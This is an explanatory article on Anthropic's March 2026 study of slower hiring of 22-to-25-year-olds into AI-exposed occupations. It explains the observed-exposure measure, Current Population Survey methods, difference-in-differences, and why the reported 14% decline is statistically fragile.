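# Slower hiring of workers aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed jobs: the finding in Anthropic's March 2026 labor-market study

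## What did Anthropic's study find about workers aged 22 to 25?

In March 2026, two economists at Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, reported that Americans aged 22 to 25 had become less likely to start jobs in the occupations where people use AI most. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, estimated that this group's rate of entry into the most exposed occupations was about 14% lower in the period since ChatGPT's release in November 2022 than in 2022. Workers older than 25 showed no such decline, and unemployment did not clearly rise among workers in the exposed occupations, young or old.

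Anthropic's study describes the 14% drop as "just barely statistically significant", meaning that it narrowly passes the usual test for ruling out chance. The drop is also from a low monthly rate. In a typical month, about 2% of people this age start a job in one of the least exposed occupations, and that rate held steady. The rate for the most exposed occupations began to diverge from it in 2024 and fell by about half a percentage point, or five fewer starts a month for every thousand young people.

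Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory published the study on March 5, 2026. Four outside researchers commented on drafts. One was Martha Gimbel, whose work at the Budget Lab at Yale had found only unremarkable changes in the mix of American jobs since ChatGPT's release. TechInformed reported that Anthropic corrected the chart of job starts three days after publication, because the labels for its two groups were swapped.

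The finding on youth hiring was a side result. The study's first aim was to introduce a new measure, observed exposure, which scores an occupation by how much of its work already shows up in people's use of Claude. Its second was to set up a method for detecting harm to workers that Massenkoff and McCrory could run again as new data arrived. They wanted the method in place early because economists have a poor record of predicting and measuring job losses. One prominent attempt to identify jobs that companies could move abroad marked about a quarter of US jobs as vulnerable, but a decade later most of those jobs were still growing healthily. Researchers still disagree about how many jobs industrial robots and Chinese imports eliminated. The pandemic put so many people out of work so fast that its effect was clear without sophisticated statistics, but Massenkoff and McCrory thought AI's effects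 might be more like the internet's, slow and hard to separate from other changes. On publication day Axios, in *Anthropic launches AI job destruction detector* (2026), described the project as an early-warning system for white-collar job losses.

Anthropic's study focused mainly on unemployment because an unemployed person wants a job and has not found one. By contrast, a drop in job advertisements for one role may do little harm if a related role has more openings. The study examined workers aged 22 to 25 because a Stanford University study of payroll records had already reported falling employment at that age in AI-exposed jobs.

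Economists usually measure an occupation's exposure to AI by breaking it into tasks and asking which of them AI could do or speed up. AI can grade homework but cannot manage a classroom, so a teacher is less exposed than someone who could do the whole job remotely. Exposure doesn't imply that a worker will lose the job, since AI may just as well make that worker more productive. On Anthropic's measure, computer programmers rank highest, followed by customer service representatives, while cooks, bartenders and lifeguards score zero. The study compares the quarter of workers with the highest scores to the 30% who score zero.

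McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, returned to the subject in a July 2026 essay. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that newer data still showed no relative rise in unemployment among exposed workers, but that hiring of young workers into exposed jobs had softened over the previous year. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. The unemployment rate was 4.2% in June 2026.

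### The survey and its definition of unemployment

Both the hiring and unemployment results come from the Current Population Survey (CPS), the monthly household survey used to calculate the official US unemployment rate. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *How the Government Measures Unemployment*, the sample has about 60,000 eligible households, or about 110,000 people, each month. Census Bureau interviewers ask what each household member was doing in one particular week, usually the one that includes the 12th of the month.

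A household takes part for four months in a row, leaves for eight, and returns for the same four calendar months a year later. About three quarters of the sample therefore carries over from one month to the next, so researchers can use the survey to study hiring. If someone has no job in March and is working as a programmer in April, comparing the two interviews shows a job start. The job-start rate, which the study also calls the job finding rate, is the share of a group who report a job they did not have the month before.

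Interviewers never ask people whether they are unemployed. The Bureau works it out from other answers, and sorts everyone aged 16 and over (apart from people in institutions and on active military duty) into three classes:

- Employed people did any work at all for pay or profit during the week, or had a job from which they were temporarily absent. Part-time and temporary work counts.
- Unemployed people had no job, were available to start one, and had actively looked for work in the previous four weeks. Sending an application counts as looking; reading job advertisements does not. People waiting for an employer to recall them from a temporary layoff also belong here, whether or not they are looking.
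- Everyone else is outside the labor force.

The unemployment rate is the number of unemployed people divided by the total number of employed and unemployed people. It excludes people outside the labor force.

When a new graduate who hoped to become a programmer gets no offer, the unemployment rate goes up only if the graduate keeps applying and has no other job. The Bureau counts a graduate who takes a few café shifts a week as employed, and one who stops looking and enrolls in a master's program as outside the labor force.

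The difference between not working and being unemployed matters a good deal at this age. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) expanded the unemployment rate of recent graduates to include those who said in the survey that they wanted a job but who did not meet the official definition of unemployment. This broader rate was nearly two percentage points higher, but it also showed no statistically significant increase in the summer of 2026.

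### Employment, hiring and separations

Three quantities are easy to run together in this debate. Employment is the number of people who have jobs at a given moment. Hiring is the number who start jobs over some period, and separations are the number who leave them, whether they quit or the employer dismisses them. One line of arithmetic connects them:

$$\text{employment next month} = \text{employment this month} + \text{hires} - \text{separations}$$

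Suppose an occupation has 1,000 young workers, and 30 join and 30 leave each month, so employment stays constant. If hiring falls by 14%, to about 26 a month, and 30 still leave, the occupation loses about four young workers a month. After a year it has roughly 950, even though employers have not dismissed anyone who would otherwise have stayed.

If separations also fell to 26, because people who see fewer openings elsewhere keep their jobs, employment would again be flat at 1,000. A newcomer would still face fewer openings than before, but a count of people in jobs would not show this. *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* (2026), by economists at the St. Louis Fed, similarly describes the recent American labor market as a "low-hire, low-fire" economy in which firms keep their existing workers and hire fewer new ones.

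Workers also leave the 22-to-25 age group by turning 26. Because the group spans only four years, about a quarter of its members age out each year, and it depends on new entrants to replace them. A slowdown in hiring can therefore shrink the number of 22-to-25-year-olds in an occupation quite fast, even if all of them keep their jobs.

Anthropic's 14% figure measures hiring. It does not mean that 14% of young programmers or customer service representatives lost their jobs, or that 14% fewer of them are at work. The Stanford study measured employment, the number of young people on payrolls, so its percentages are not directly comparable with Anthropic's. Using CPS data, Atkinson and Yamco, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, found in *Young workers’ employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure* that employment of 20-to-24-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had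 slipped mainly because fewer people were entering those occupations, above all from outside the labor force. They found no matching rise in the number going from work into unemployment.

### How a difference-in-differences comparison works

Comparing hiring into exposed occupations before and after ChatGPT cannot show whether any change was specific to those occupations, because hiring may have slowed everywhere. Comparing exposed with unexposed occupations only after ChatGPT cannot show this either, because the two groups already differed. Just before ChatGPT came out, workers in the most exposed quarter earned 47% more on average than those with zero exposure and were almost four times as likely to hold a graduate degree.

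Difference-in-differences combines both comparisons. In the simplest version, described in the 2022 paper *Two-stage differences in differences*, the researcher averages the outcome for each group in each period, which gives four numbers, and then subtracts one group's change from the other's. The numbers below are invented.

| Job starts per 10,000 young people per month | Before | After | Change |
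|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed occupations | 300 | 240 | −60 |
| Unexposed occupations | 200 | 170 | −30 |

Starts in exposed occupations fell by 60, but starts in unexposed ones fell by 30 over the same months, and the method treats those 30 as the general slowdown that would have reached the exposed occupations anyway. What remains is the difference between the two differences:

$$(240 - 300) - (170 - 200) = -30$$

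That is a 10% fall from the exposed occupations' starting level of 300, compared with the 20% that a simple before-and-after comparison would have given. The subtraction removes the lasting gap between the groups, 300 against 200, so the gap doesn't distort the estimate.

All of this depends on the parallel trends assumption. *CausalReasoningBenchmark* (2026), a collection of test problems in causal inference, defines it as the condition that the two groups would have followed parallel paths over time without the event under study. Researchers can't check this directly because they can't observe what would have happened after 2022 without ChatGPT, so they look at whether the groups moved together beforehand.

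Unemployment among workers with high and low exposure to AI can diverge for reasons unrelated to AI. When the pandemic arrived, unemployment rose far more among workers with little exposure, who more often had to do their jobs in person. A difference-in-differences comparison centered on early 2020 would therefore have found a large "effect" of being unexposed to AI. Similarly, the estimate would include the effect of anything other than AI that hurt programmers but not cooks after November 2022.

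The result also depends on whether the comparison uses numbers or percentages. In the invented example, the unexposed occupations lost 30 starts out of 200, or 15%. If a general slowdown cuts hiring by the same percentage everywhere, rather than by the same number, the exposed occupations would have lost 45 starts even without AI. That would leave 15 of the 60 lost starts to explain, half as many as before.

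### Why economists look at entrants first

If AI were starting to shrink an occupation, there is good reason to expect the first signs among people trying to enter it. Autor and Dorn (2009), in *This Job is “Getting Old”*, explain why, using an earlier wave of automation. Experienced workers tend to stay in a declining occupation because their skills are worth most there, while young people have not yet built up those skills and can go elsewhere. Employers may also respond to falling demand by hiring fewer beginners. As a result, the average age of workers in a declining occupation rises. Across 330 US occupations between 1980 and 2005, workers' average age rose by 3.3 years, and it rose by a further 0.78 years for each percentage point that an occupation lost in its share of total employment.

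Later work followed individual workers. In a column for VoxEU, an economics website, Cortes and three coauthors summarized their 2014 research on "routine" jobs, such as clerical work and machine operation, which follow set procedures and are fairly easy to automate. More than one in three American adults worked in such a job in the late 1980s, compared with about one in four when the column was written. Most of the decline came from fewer people moving into these jobs, and very little from changes in how often people quit or lost them. Entry fell most steeply among people aged 16 to 34.

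Anthropic's study found the same broad pattern, in which entry fell among young workers but not among those over 25, and unemployment did not clearly rise. That is some reason to take a barely significant number seriously. But young people are also the first to be affected by an ordinary slowdown, when employers of every kind put off hiring. The St. Louis Fed economists found that the general decline in job openings accounted for most of the deterioration in 18-to-24-year-olds' position between April 2023 and December 2025, and that growing demand for AI skills played a smaller part.

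## How does the study decide which jobs are exposed to AI?

Massenkoff and McCrory broke each occupation into tasks, checked which ones appear in work-related use of Claude, and added up the share of working time those tasks take. The result is the occupation's observed exposure, a score between 0 and 1 that the study usually gives as a percentage. This score determines which young people count as entering an exposed occupation, so the 14% fall in job starts depends on it.

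### From a task list to a score

The task lists come from O\*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor that describes about 800 occupations in short statements of what workers do. Flight attendants announce delays, for example, and architects visit building sites to check the work against the plans. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, MIT researchers Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) used a recent version with 18,796 pairings of an occupation with a task, or about 20 tasks per detailed occupation.

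For each task, Massenkoff and McCrory used a rating of what AI could do in principle, called theoretical exposure (β), which Tyna Eloundou and three coauthors published in 2023. A task gets 1 if a large language model (the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude) could at least halve the time it takes, at the same quality. It gets 0.5 if the model would need added software to do that, such as tools for looking up information or processing images, and 0 if the model couldn't do it even with added software. The Stanford payroll study also used these ratings.

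The study draws its data on how people use AI from the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports and datasets that Anthropic began in February 2025. Anthropic samples people's use of Claude and matches it to O\*NET tasks. Massenkoff and McCrory used the samples from August and November 2025, which include both conversations with Claude and traffic through its API, which companies use to build Claude into their own software. They split the count among O\*NET tasks that were very similar in meaning.

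A task counts as covered if its β is at least 0.5 and it has at least 100 work-related uses in the data, or about one in every 40,000. Authorizing drug refills for pharmacies has a β of 1, but Anthropic had not observed Claude doing it, so it scores zero.

Massenkoff and McCrory then weight each covered task by how people use Claude for it. Automation, in which Claude does the task in place of a person, gets full weight, while augmentation, in which Claude helps a person do it, gets half. They chose these weights because they thought automated use was more likely to affect jobs.

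Mouchel and colleagues restate the formula from the study's appendix. With the symbols simplified, the score of task $i$ is

$$r_i = \mathbf{1}\{U_i \ge 100\} \times \mathbf{1}\{\beta_i \ge 0.5\} \times \alpha_i$$

where $U_i$ is the number of work-related uses and each $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. The weight $\alpha_i$ is

$$\alpha_i = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{C_i a_i + P_i}{C_i + P_i}$$

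Here $C_i$ is the number of work-related conversations on Claude.ai, $a_i$ is the share of them that are automated, and $P_i$ is the number of API uses, all of which count as automated. A task with 200 conversations, half of them automated, and 100 API uses has 200 automated uses out of 300, so it scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 2/3, or about 0.83.

The occupation's score is the average of its task scores, weighted by the share of time $w_i$ that each task takes:

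$$R = \frac{\sum_i w_i r_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Take an invented job in which people use Claude for two of the three tasks:

| Task | Share of time | Task score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully automated | 40% | 1 | 0.40 |
| Augmented | 30% | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Not covered | 30% | 0 | 0 |
| Whole job | 100% | | 0.55 |

The 0.55 score contains almost no information about how much of the work AI is doing, because a task with 100 uses passes the threshold just as a task with a million does. Yu (2026) averaged the same task scores in *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?*, a study of working conditions, and cautions that the averages don't measure the percentage of workers using AI or the share of working time that AI has automated.

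The person using Claude doesn't have to hold the job that the task belongs to. A marketing manager who has Claude write a program may add to the count for a programmer's task. This seems to be common. In a survey of Claude users for Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), 23% of respondents worked in management, but management tasks made up 4% of sessions.

### What the scores look like

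Claude covers about 75% of the work of computer programmers, about 70% for customer service representatives and 67% for data entry keyers. Companies increasingly handle the main tasks of customer service representatives through the API. Seampoint's *What Anthropic's Deployment Data Reveals*, a commentary by a company with its own estimates of how much work can be delegated to AI, also lists database architects at 57.9%.

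Claude covers 33% of tasks across computer and mathematical occupations as a whole, although a language model could speed up 94% of them according to the β ratings. The theoretical figure for office and administrative work is 90%. Massenkoff and McCrory suggest that some of the gap comes from tasks that models still cannot do, and the rest from obstacles that delay adoption, such as legal limits, the need for particular software, or the need for a person to check the output.

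Tasks with a β of 0.5 or 1 account for 97% of Claude use, but far from all such tasks show any use. Mouchel and colleagues counted 1,354 tasks with a score above zero among the roughly 18,000 in Anthropic's released file, so the ranking of American occupations is based on about one task in thirteen. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that 85% of tasks had no Claude use in the August 2025 data.

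An occupation's measured exposure can depend heavily on the scoring method, as data entry shows. *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) used an older Economic Index method that divides Claude conversations among occupations. By that method, programmers account for 6.16% of Claude use and data entry keyers for 0.02%, which would put keyers among the least exposed workers in the country. The older scores used conversations from December 2024 and January 2025, before Anthropic added business traffic to the data. They also measured an occupation's share of all Claude use, whereas the March 2026 score measures how much of the occupation's own work is covered. The newer approach makes more sense for a question about jobs, because a small occupation can be heavily exposed without generating much traffic.

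Massenkoff and McCrory checked their scores against the Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections of job growth in every occupation from 2024 to 2034. For each additional 10 percentage points of observed exposure, projected growth is 0.6 points lower. At that rate, an occupation as exposed as programming would grow about 4.5 points less over the decade than one with no exposure. The β ratings alone show no such link. Massenkoff and McCrory say the link between observed exposure and projected growth offers "some validation", though they call it slight. They also point out that the government's past forecasts did little better than extending existing trends in a straight line, which weakens that support.

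### The exposed and unexposed groups

To compare hiring, Massenkoff and McCrory matched the scores to the occupations people report in the Current Population Survey. The unexposed group is the 30% of workers whose jobs score zero because none of their tasks appeared often enough in the Claude data. It includes dishwashers and motorcycle mechanics. The exposed group is the quarter of workers with the highest scores, and the remaining 45% are in neither group.

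Just before ChatGPT came out, people in the exposed group were better paid and more educated than those in the comparison group. They were also 16 percentage points more likely to be women, 11 points more likely to be white, and almost twice as likely to be Asian. The study largely compares office workers with people who cook, clean, serve and repair.

The exposed group also includes jobs with a wide range of scores. When Hyman and colleagues applied the March 2026 scores to unemployment claims in California, a score of only 0.096 was enough to reach the top quarter. They ranked claims and averaged the scores over broader occupations, so the cut-off among all American workers may be somewhat different. Still, the low cut-off suggests that many "exposed" workers are in jobs where Claude covers perhaps a tenth or a fifth of the work, compared with 75% for programmers.

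Economists disagree about whether so little coverage should affect hiring at all, and Massenkoff and McCrory cite work that reaches different conclusions. Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb consider jobs in which one badly done task ruins the whole product. Employment in those jobs might not change until AI has reached every task. Menaka Hampole and colleagues argue that higher average exposure reduces demand for workers, but that this can be offset if the exposure is concentrated in a few tasks. David Autor and Neil Thompson stress how much expertise the remaining tasks require. Massenkoff and McCrory chose the simpler assumption that any effects would reach the most exposed workers first.

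### How much depends on Claude's users

The measure's most serious weakness is that it covers only one company's product. People who work with ChatGPT, Gemini or a specialist legal service don't appear in the data, and Claude's users are an unusual group. In the first release of the Economic Index, Anthropic found that 37.2% of conversations concerned computer and mathematical tasks. People in those occupations made up about 30% of respondents to its 2026 survey but only 4% of American workers. Hyman and colleagues warn that if Claude's users come heavily from one industry, such as software, the older method, which is based on how much they use it, will reflect Anthropic's share of that market. The March 2026 scores are less vulnerable because heavy use of one task can't raise the score of another, but a task that people do mainly with other products can still fail to reach the threshold.

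Mouchel and colleagues measured this kind of bias and found that relying on Claude data made exposure look more concentrated in well-paid work. They built their own exposure index from ratings by seven openly available AI models, then adjusted it to fit Anthropic's task scores. Before the adjustment, average exposure was 3.9 times as high among the best-paid fifth of American workers as among the worst-paid fifth, and afterwards it was 4.9 times as high.

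Cooks and lifeguards probably belong in the unexposed group whatever data the study uses. Errors are more likely among desk jobs, where an occupation can miss the top quarter for exposure because its workers prefer another AI product. The exposed group would then be weighted toward programming and related jobs, and the hiring results would partly describe the market for software workers. Surveys can avoid this problem. *What Work Does Generative AI Do* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) uses a national survey that has measured generative AI use at work task by task since August 2025.

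### How much depends on judgment

Massenkoff and McCrory acknowledge that they made judgment calls at every step, such as what counts as significant use and how much more automation should count than augmentation. They recalculated the scores under many other choices, and the ranking of occupations barely changed. This is reassuring for the hiring result, because the comparison uses only an occupation's rank. The makeup of the unexposed group is less certain, because the usage threshold defines it and a higher threshold would give more occupations a score of zero. Every version they tested would still rely on Claude data.

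The half weight for augmentation probably matters little. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* found that automated and augmented uses were about equally common for most tasks, so the distinction affects only a few. According to Mouchel and colleagues, the median score among tasks that score above zero is 0.91, which means the formula counts about 82% of a typical covered task's use as automated. That share is high partly because the formula counts all API traffic as automated. In its September 2025 report, Anthropic classified only 77% of business API use as automated, compared with about 50% of use on Claude.ai. The scores are therefore closer to a plain share of time spent on covered tasks than the description of the weights suggests.

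The time shares are less certain because Massenkoff and McCrory asked Claude to estimate how workers divide their time, which is quick but hard to verify. *Estimating time spent on work tasks* (2026) found that switching from weights based on task category to estimated time shares moved some occupations into and out of the 25 most exposed. That test used the β ratings, but the Anthropic scores average over the same kind of task list and could shift in the same way.

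The scores also don't measure how well Claude does the work. In its January 2026 report, Anthropic found that job exposure looked different once it accounted for Claude's success rate. Claude did well at large parts of the work of data entry keyers and database architects, but it succeeded less often on tasks that take people longer.

### Ratings from 2023, usage from 2025

Eloundou and coauthors made the β ratings in early 2023 with a model in mind that was weak by present standards. On its own, it could take in only 2,000 words and had no access to recent facts. The formula gives a zero to any task they rated 0, however often people now use Claude for it. In the 2025 data, this excludes only about 3% of Claude use, but that share would grow if models took on more tasks that seemed out of reach in 2023.

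The 0.5 rating is a bigger source of doubt about the theoretical figures. Mouchel and colleagues found that 41.4% of tasks have this rating, and the data provide no basis for deciding how much credit a speed-up should get if it depends on software that may not exist. If these tasks get the usual half credit, 36.2 million Americans work in occupations with a theoretical exposure above 0.5. That number falls to 5.5 million with no credit and rises to 74.1 million with full credit. Observed exposure is less sensitive to this choice because it uses β only as a pass mark, which tasks rated 0.5 and 1 both meet.

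Massenkoff and McCrory used Claude conversations from 2025 to sort occupations for the whole period since 2016. Keeping the groups fixed prevents an occupation from switching groups partway through and creating a false change in hiring. But it means that an occupation whose workers started using Claude only in 2025 counts as exposed from November 2022 onward. Slow hiring could also help put an occupation in the exposed group, if firms that had stopped hiring beginners for some other reason had their remaining staff use Claude to get through the work.

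The β ratings partly address that worry because they predate most of the hiring slowdown. Mouchel and colleagues found that they rank occupations in a fairly similar order to observed exposure, with a rank correlation of 0.70 (1 would mean the same order). So most of the sorting does not depend on what happened after 2023, though some of it clearly does. Among tasks that Eloundou and coauthors considered feasible, knowing whether a task was rated 0.5 or 1 was barely better than chance for predicting whether people would do it with Claude.

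Massenkoff and McCrory intended to update the scores as new usage data came in. In June 2026 Anthropic replaced the seven-day samples used in earlier reports with continuous sampling at a higher rate, and it published separate monthly figures for conversations with Claude and for API traffic. Its June report compared observed exposure, which it cited as earlier work, with what about 9,700 Claude users said about their own jobs. These users reported that AI could do more of their work than the observed exposure of their occupations would suggest, although regular users of Claude may well be better placed than their colleagues to give it work.

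Researchers including Yu and Mouchel and colleagues were still using the March scores in November 2026. Rescoring occupations with the newer data would take some care, because in a larger sample more tasks would reach 100 uses even if nobody had changed how they work. Some occupations would leave the zero group for that reason alone.

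## How was the 14% fall measured, and how firm is it?

Massenkoff and McCrory measured hiring by comparing successive monthly CPS interviews of people aged 22 to 25 and counting job starts. They sorted the starts by the occupation entered, then plotted one line for the most exposed quarter and another for the occupations that score zero.

Suppose interviewers reach 1,000 people aged 22 to 25 in both March and April. If 20 of them have started work by April as cooks, dishwashers or in other unexposed jobs, the unexposed rate is 2%. If 15 have started as programmers, customer service representatives or in other highly exposed jobs, the exposed rate is 1.5%. People who started jobs with exposure between these two groups count toward neither rate. Both rates are shares of the same 1,000 people, so they show where young people find work, not how likely an application is to succeed. The exposed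 rate would fall if employers offered fewer of these jobs, but also if fewer young people looked for them.

For the estimate itself, Massenkoff and McCrory used a difference-in-differences comparison. If $e$ is the average monthly rate of starts in exposed occupations and $u$ the rate in unexposed ones, the change in the gap is

$$(e_{\text{after}} - u_{\text{after}}) - (e_{2022} - u_{2022})$$

Dividing this by $e_{2022}$ expresses it as a percentage of the exposed occupations' 2022 rate of job starts. The rate in unexposed occupations stayed near 2% a month, so the estimate comes almost entirely from the decline in exposed occupations. For the same reason, comparing the two groups in absolute or percentage terms gives similar results.

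Anthropic corrected swapped labels on the study's chart of job starts on March 8, TechInformed reported. The earlier version seemed to show the opposite of the finding, with young people starting fewer of the jobs in which hardly anyone uses Claude and about as many as before in the exposed ones. The correction did not change the 14% estimate, which Anthropic's page for the study still gave in the same words in late November 2026. Early copies of the chart may still have the swapped labels.

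### Half a percentage point and 14%

The study gives two figures for the fall, which measure different things. The monthly hiring rate in exposed occupations had dropped by roughly half a percentage point once the two lines separated in 2024. The 14% is an average over the whole period since ChatGPT's release, including 2023, when the lines had not yet visibly separated.

The invented rates below are consistent with both.

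| Year | Monthly starts in exposed occupations | Fall from 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2.00% | |
| 2023 | 2.00% | 0% |
| 2024 | 1.66% | 17% |
| 2025 | 1.50% | 25% |
| Average, 2023 to 2025 | 1.72% | 14% |

By the last year, the hiring rate had fallen by half a point, a quarter of its starting level. The 14% figure is the average fall, 0.28 points, which is smaller because it includes a year in which the rate did not fall. The two figures cover different months. If they covered the same ones, the starting rate would have to be about 3.6%, nearly twice the rate in unexposed occupations.

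If the decline is real and has lasted, 14% understates how much harder it had become by 2025 to enter an exposed occupation. But the later, larger number is less certain because it is based on fewer months of data.

Because the drop begins in 2024, it could be a delayed response to ChatGPT's release, but not an immediate one. Companies needed time to work out what to do with the new tools, and the tools themselves improved. Using payroll records, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) also found that the link between AI exposure and falling youth employment began in 2024, not in late 2022 or 2023, after controlling for a broad set of other factors. Finding a similar start date in two unrelated data sources makes that date more credible, but it doesn't show what happened in 2024.

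### What "just barely" significant means

Economists usually call an estimate statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. To meet this threshold, an estimate must be at least about twice its standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance. If the 14% estimate only just meets it, the standard error must be about 7 points, and the 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, must run from almost zero to about 28%.

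That range is very wide, running from hardly any change in young people's entry into exposed occupations to an average fall of more than a quarter over three years. The test also doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the decline is real, because that probability depends on how plausible a decline was beforehand and how many other things the researchers tested.

Estimates that are only just statistically significant also tend to be too large. Suppose the true fall was 7%. With a standard error of 7 points, a study would find a significant decline only about one time in six, and its estimate would then be at least 14%, twice the true fall. Nobody knows whether the 14% estimate is too large for this reason, but if another team repeated the study with fresh data, they would be more likely to find a smaller fall than a larger one.

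### How few people the estimate rests on

The uncertainty is so large because the survey includes few young people who have just started a job. Of the 110,000 or so people in each month's sample, perhaps 5,000, and probably fewer, are aged 22 to 25 and also took part the month before. At 2% a month, about 100 of them would report starting an unexposed job. A half-point fall in the monthly rate of starting exposed jobs would mean 25 fewer starts.

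With 5,000 people and a true rate of 2%, monthly figures would commonly range from 1.6% to 2.4% by chance alone. One month is too little data to detect a half-point fall with any confidence, so the estimate has to average many months. With 12 months from 2022 and 36 months afterward, the margin of error on the change in the gap would be about 0.18 points, or 9% of a starting rate of 2%. The real margin seems to be closer to 14%. It should be larger than 9% because the same people appear in several months and because statisticians give some people more weight than others to make the survey match the population.

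Atkinson and Yamco, the Dallas Fed economists, had the same problem with the same survey. They warned that dividing an already small sample by age and AI exposure gives noisy estimates, so they averaged their figures over 12 months. They also used broader groups, with the most exposed third of workers instead of the most exposed quarter that Massenkoff and McCrory used.

The most recent data are also incomplete. The government did not collect the October 2025 survey, as Meng and Chen (2026) note in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a study of the same survey by two researchers at New York University. This removes two comparisons, September to October and October to November, from a period when the gap should have been near its widest.

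### One positive result among several

Besides youth hiring, Massenkoff and McCrory tested four other measures and found no clear effect in any of them. These were unemployment among all workers in exposed occupations, unemployment among 22-to-25-year-olds, official records of unemployment insurance claims, and hiring of workers over 25. They repeated the first test with cutoffs for "exposed" that ranged from the median occupation to the 95th percentile.

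Each extra test is another chance for a false alarm. If a researcher runs five independent tests at the 5% level and AI has had no effect on anything, the chance that at least one comes out positive is

$$1 - 0.95^5 \approx 0.23$$

or nearly one in four. A common remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of tests, so that each of the five has to pass at 1%. A result that barely passes at 5% would fail.

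This correction is too harsh here, I would say, if the five tests were the whole story; they are not.

The Stanford payroll study had pointed Massenkoff and McCrory to this age group, and to slower hiring as the main explanation. They tested both in a different source of data, a household survey, rather than searching through age groups until one produced a result. Chance errors in the survey are unrelated to chance errors in payroll records, so a result in the predicted direction deserves more weight than one nobody had predicted, though it is still weak evidence on its own.

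### 2022 as the starting point

The comparison starts from 2022, but that was not a normal year because employers were still hiring heavily after the pandemic. Atkinson and Yamco found that unemployed people's chances of finding a job rose considerably that year in most of the groups they studied. By late 2025 these chances had dropped, but only to around or slightly below their 2016 to 2019 average.

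A hiring boom in 2022 would make the difference-in-differences estimate of the fall too large if it lifted exposed occupations more than unexposed ones, but would not distort it if it lifted both equally. Suppose that starts in exposed occupations ran at 1.8% a month before the pandemic, rose to 2% in 2022 and then averaged 1.72%, while starts in unexposed occupations never changed. The fall would be 14% measured against 2022 but about 4% measured against the years before the pandemic, so most of the 14% would reflect the end of the boom.

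Some evidence suggests that the fall was more than the end of the 2022 hiring boom. In Atkinson and Yamco's data, young people in the most exposed occupations were the only group without a large rise in job finding that year, so they had less of a gain to lose. This is only partly relevant, because the survey classifies unemployed people by their last job, not the job they are looking for. Atkinson and Yamco's figures for people entering the labor force are closer to what Massenkoff and McCrory measured. Among young entrants, the share who found work in a highly exposed occupation in their first month peaked in November 2023 and had since fallen by more than three percentage points. Measuring from a peak exaggerates a fall, but a peak a year after ChatGPT's release fits a decline that began in 2024. After looking at past business cycles, Atkinson and Yamco concluded that the pattern was not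 a typical cyclical one.

Meng and Chen tested whether the choice of base year matters, but for employment rather than hiring. Using Anthropic's exposure scores, they found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell about 7%, relative to other occupations and to workers aged 30 to 49, between the first ten months of 2022 and the period from July 2025 to September 2026. The fall was also about 7% when measured against 2019. With exposure scores based on what AI could do in theory, the fall was about 12% against 2022, which was statistically significant, and 11% against 2019, which was not. The base year barely changed the size of the estimates, which makes it less likely that the 2022 boom explains the whole fall.

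The short base period adds uncertainty even if 2022 was an ordinary year. With 12 months before and 36 after, about three quarters of the sampling variance (the square of the standard error) comes from 2022. If the survey by chance included too many young people starting exposed jobs that year, every later month would look worse by comparison, and collecting more recent data would not correct this error.

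Starting earlier brings in the pandemic years of 2020 and 2021, when job-start rates swung widely for reasons unrelated to language models. Those swings make it hard to check whether the two groups were on parallel paths before ChatGPT, as the method assumes. They also show how far the gap can move without AI. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026) found some evidence in administrative records that trends in exposed industries had already shifted around the start of the pandemic, possibly because of remote work or rising education.

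Meng and Chen calculated how far the groups' employment paths could have drifted apart after 2022 for reasons other than AI before their estimate stopped being significant. The limit was 7% of the largest drift in the earlier years in one version, and zero in two others. An employment decline in this survey is therefore significant only if the groups would have moved almost exactly in parallel without AI. Massenkoff and McCrory's hiring estimate is unlikely to be much firmer, because it comes from the same survey, spans the same disruption and is barely significant to begin with.

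### Mistakes in recording job changes

Massenkoff and McCrory caution that surveys may measure job changes less accurately than other things. Identifying a job change requires correct answers in two months, while employment status in a given month requires only one. A mistake in either month can create a change that never happened or hide one that did. One member of the household also usually answers for everybody, and a parent or roommate may not know exactly when a 23-year-old started a new job, or what the job is.

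For this warning they cite *Measuring Employer-to-Employer Reallocation* (Fujita, Moscarini and Postel-Vinay, 2024), a study of people moving directly from one employer to another. Since the mid-1990s, CPS interviewers have asked whether each employed person still has the same employer as the month before. Missing answers rose sharply from January 2007, when the Census Bureau introduced new interviewing software. They rose again in 2008 and 2009, after a new privacy policy allowed people to keep their answers from other members of the household.

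According to a summary by the Philadelphia Fed, age and other recorded characteristics explained little of the problem with missing answers, but people who didn't answer differed in unrecorded ways related to how often they changed jobs. As a result, the survey greatly understated moves between employers. When Fujita and his coauthors filled in the missing answers with a statistical model, half of the apparent long-run decline in such moves disappeared.

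For years economists had mistaken a fault in the questionnaire for a change in the American labor market, but that fault probably did not produce the 14% fall. The number of missing answers jumped between 2007 and 2009 and kept rising gradually until 2015, well before the years that matter here. An undercount that affected exposed and unexposed occupations equally, before and after ChatGPT, would mostly cancel out. To create a false decline, the errors would have had to get worse after 2022, and mainly for young people entering exposed jobs. The question about employers also doesn't affect people who had no job the month before, such as many new graduates.

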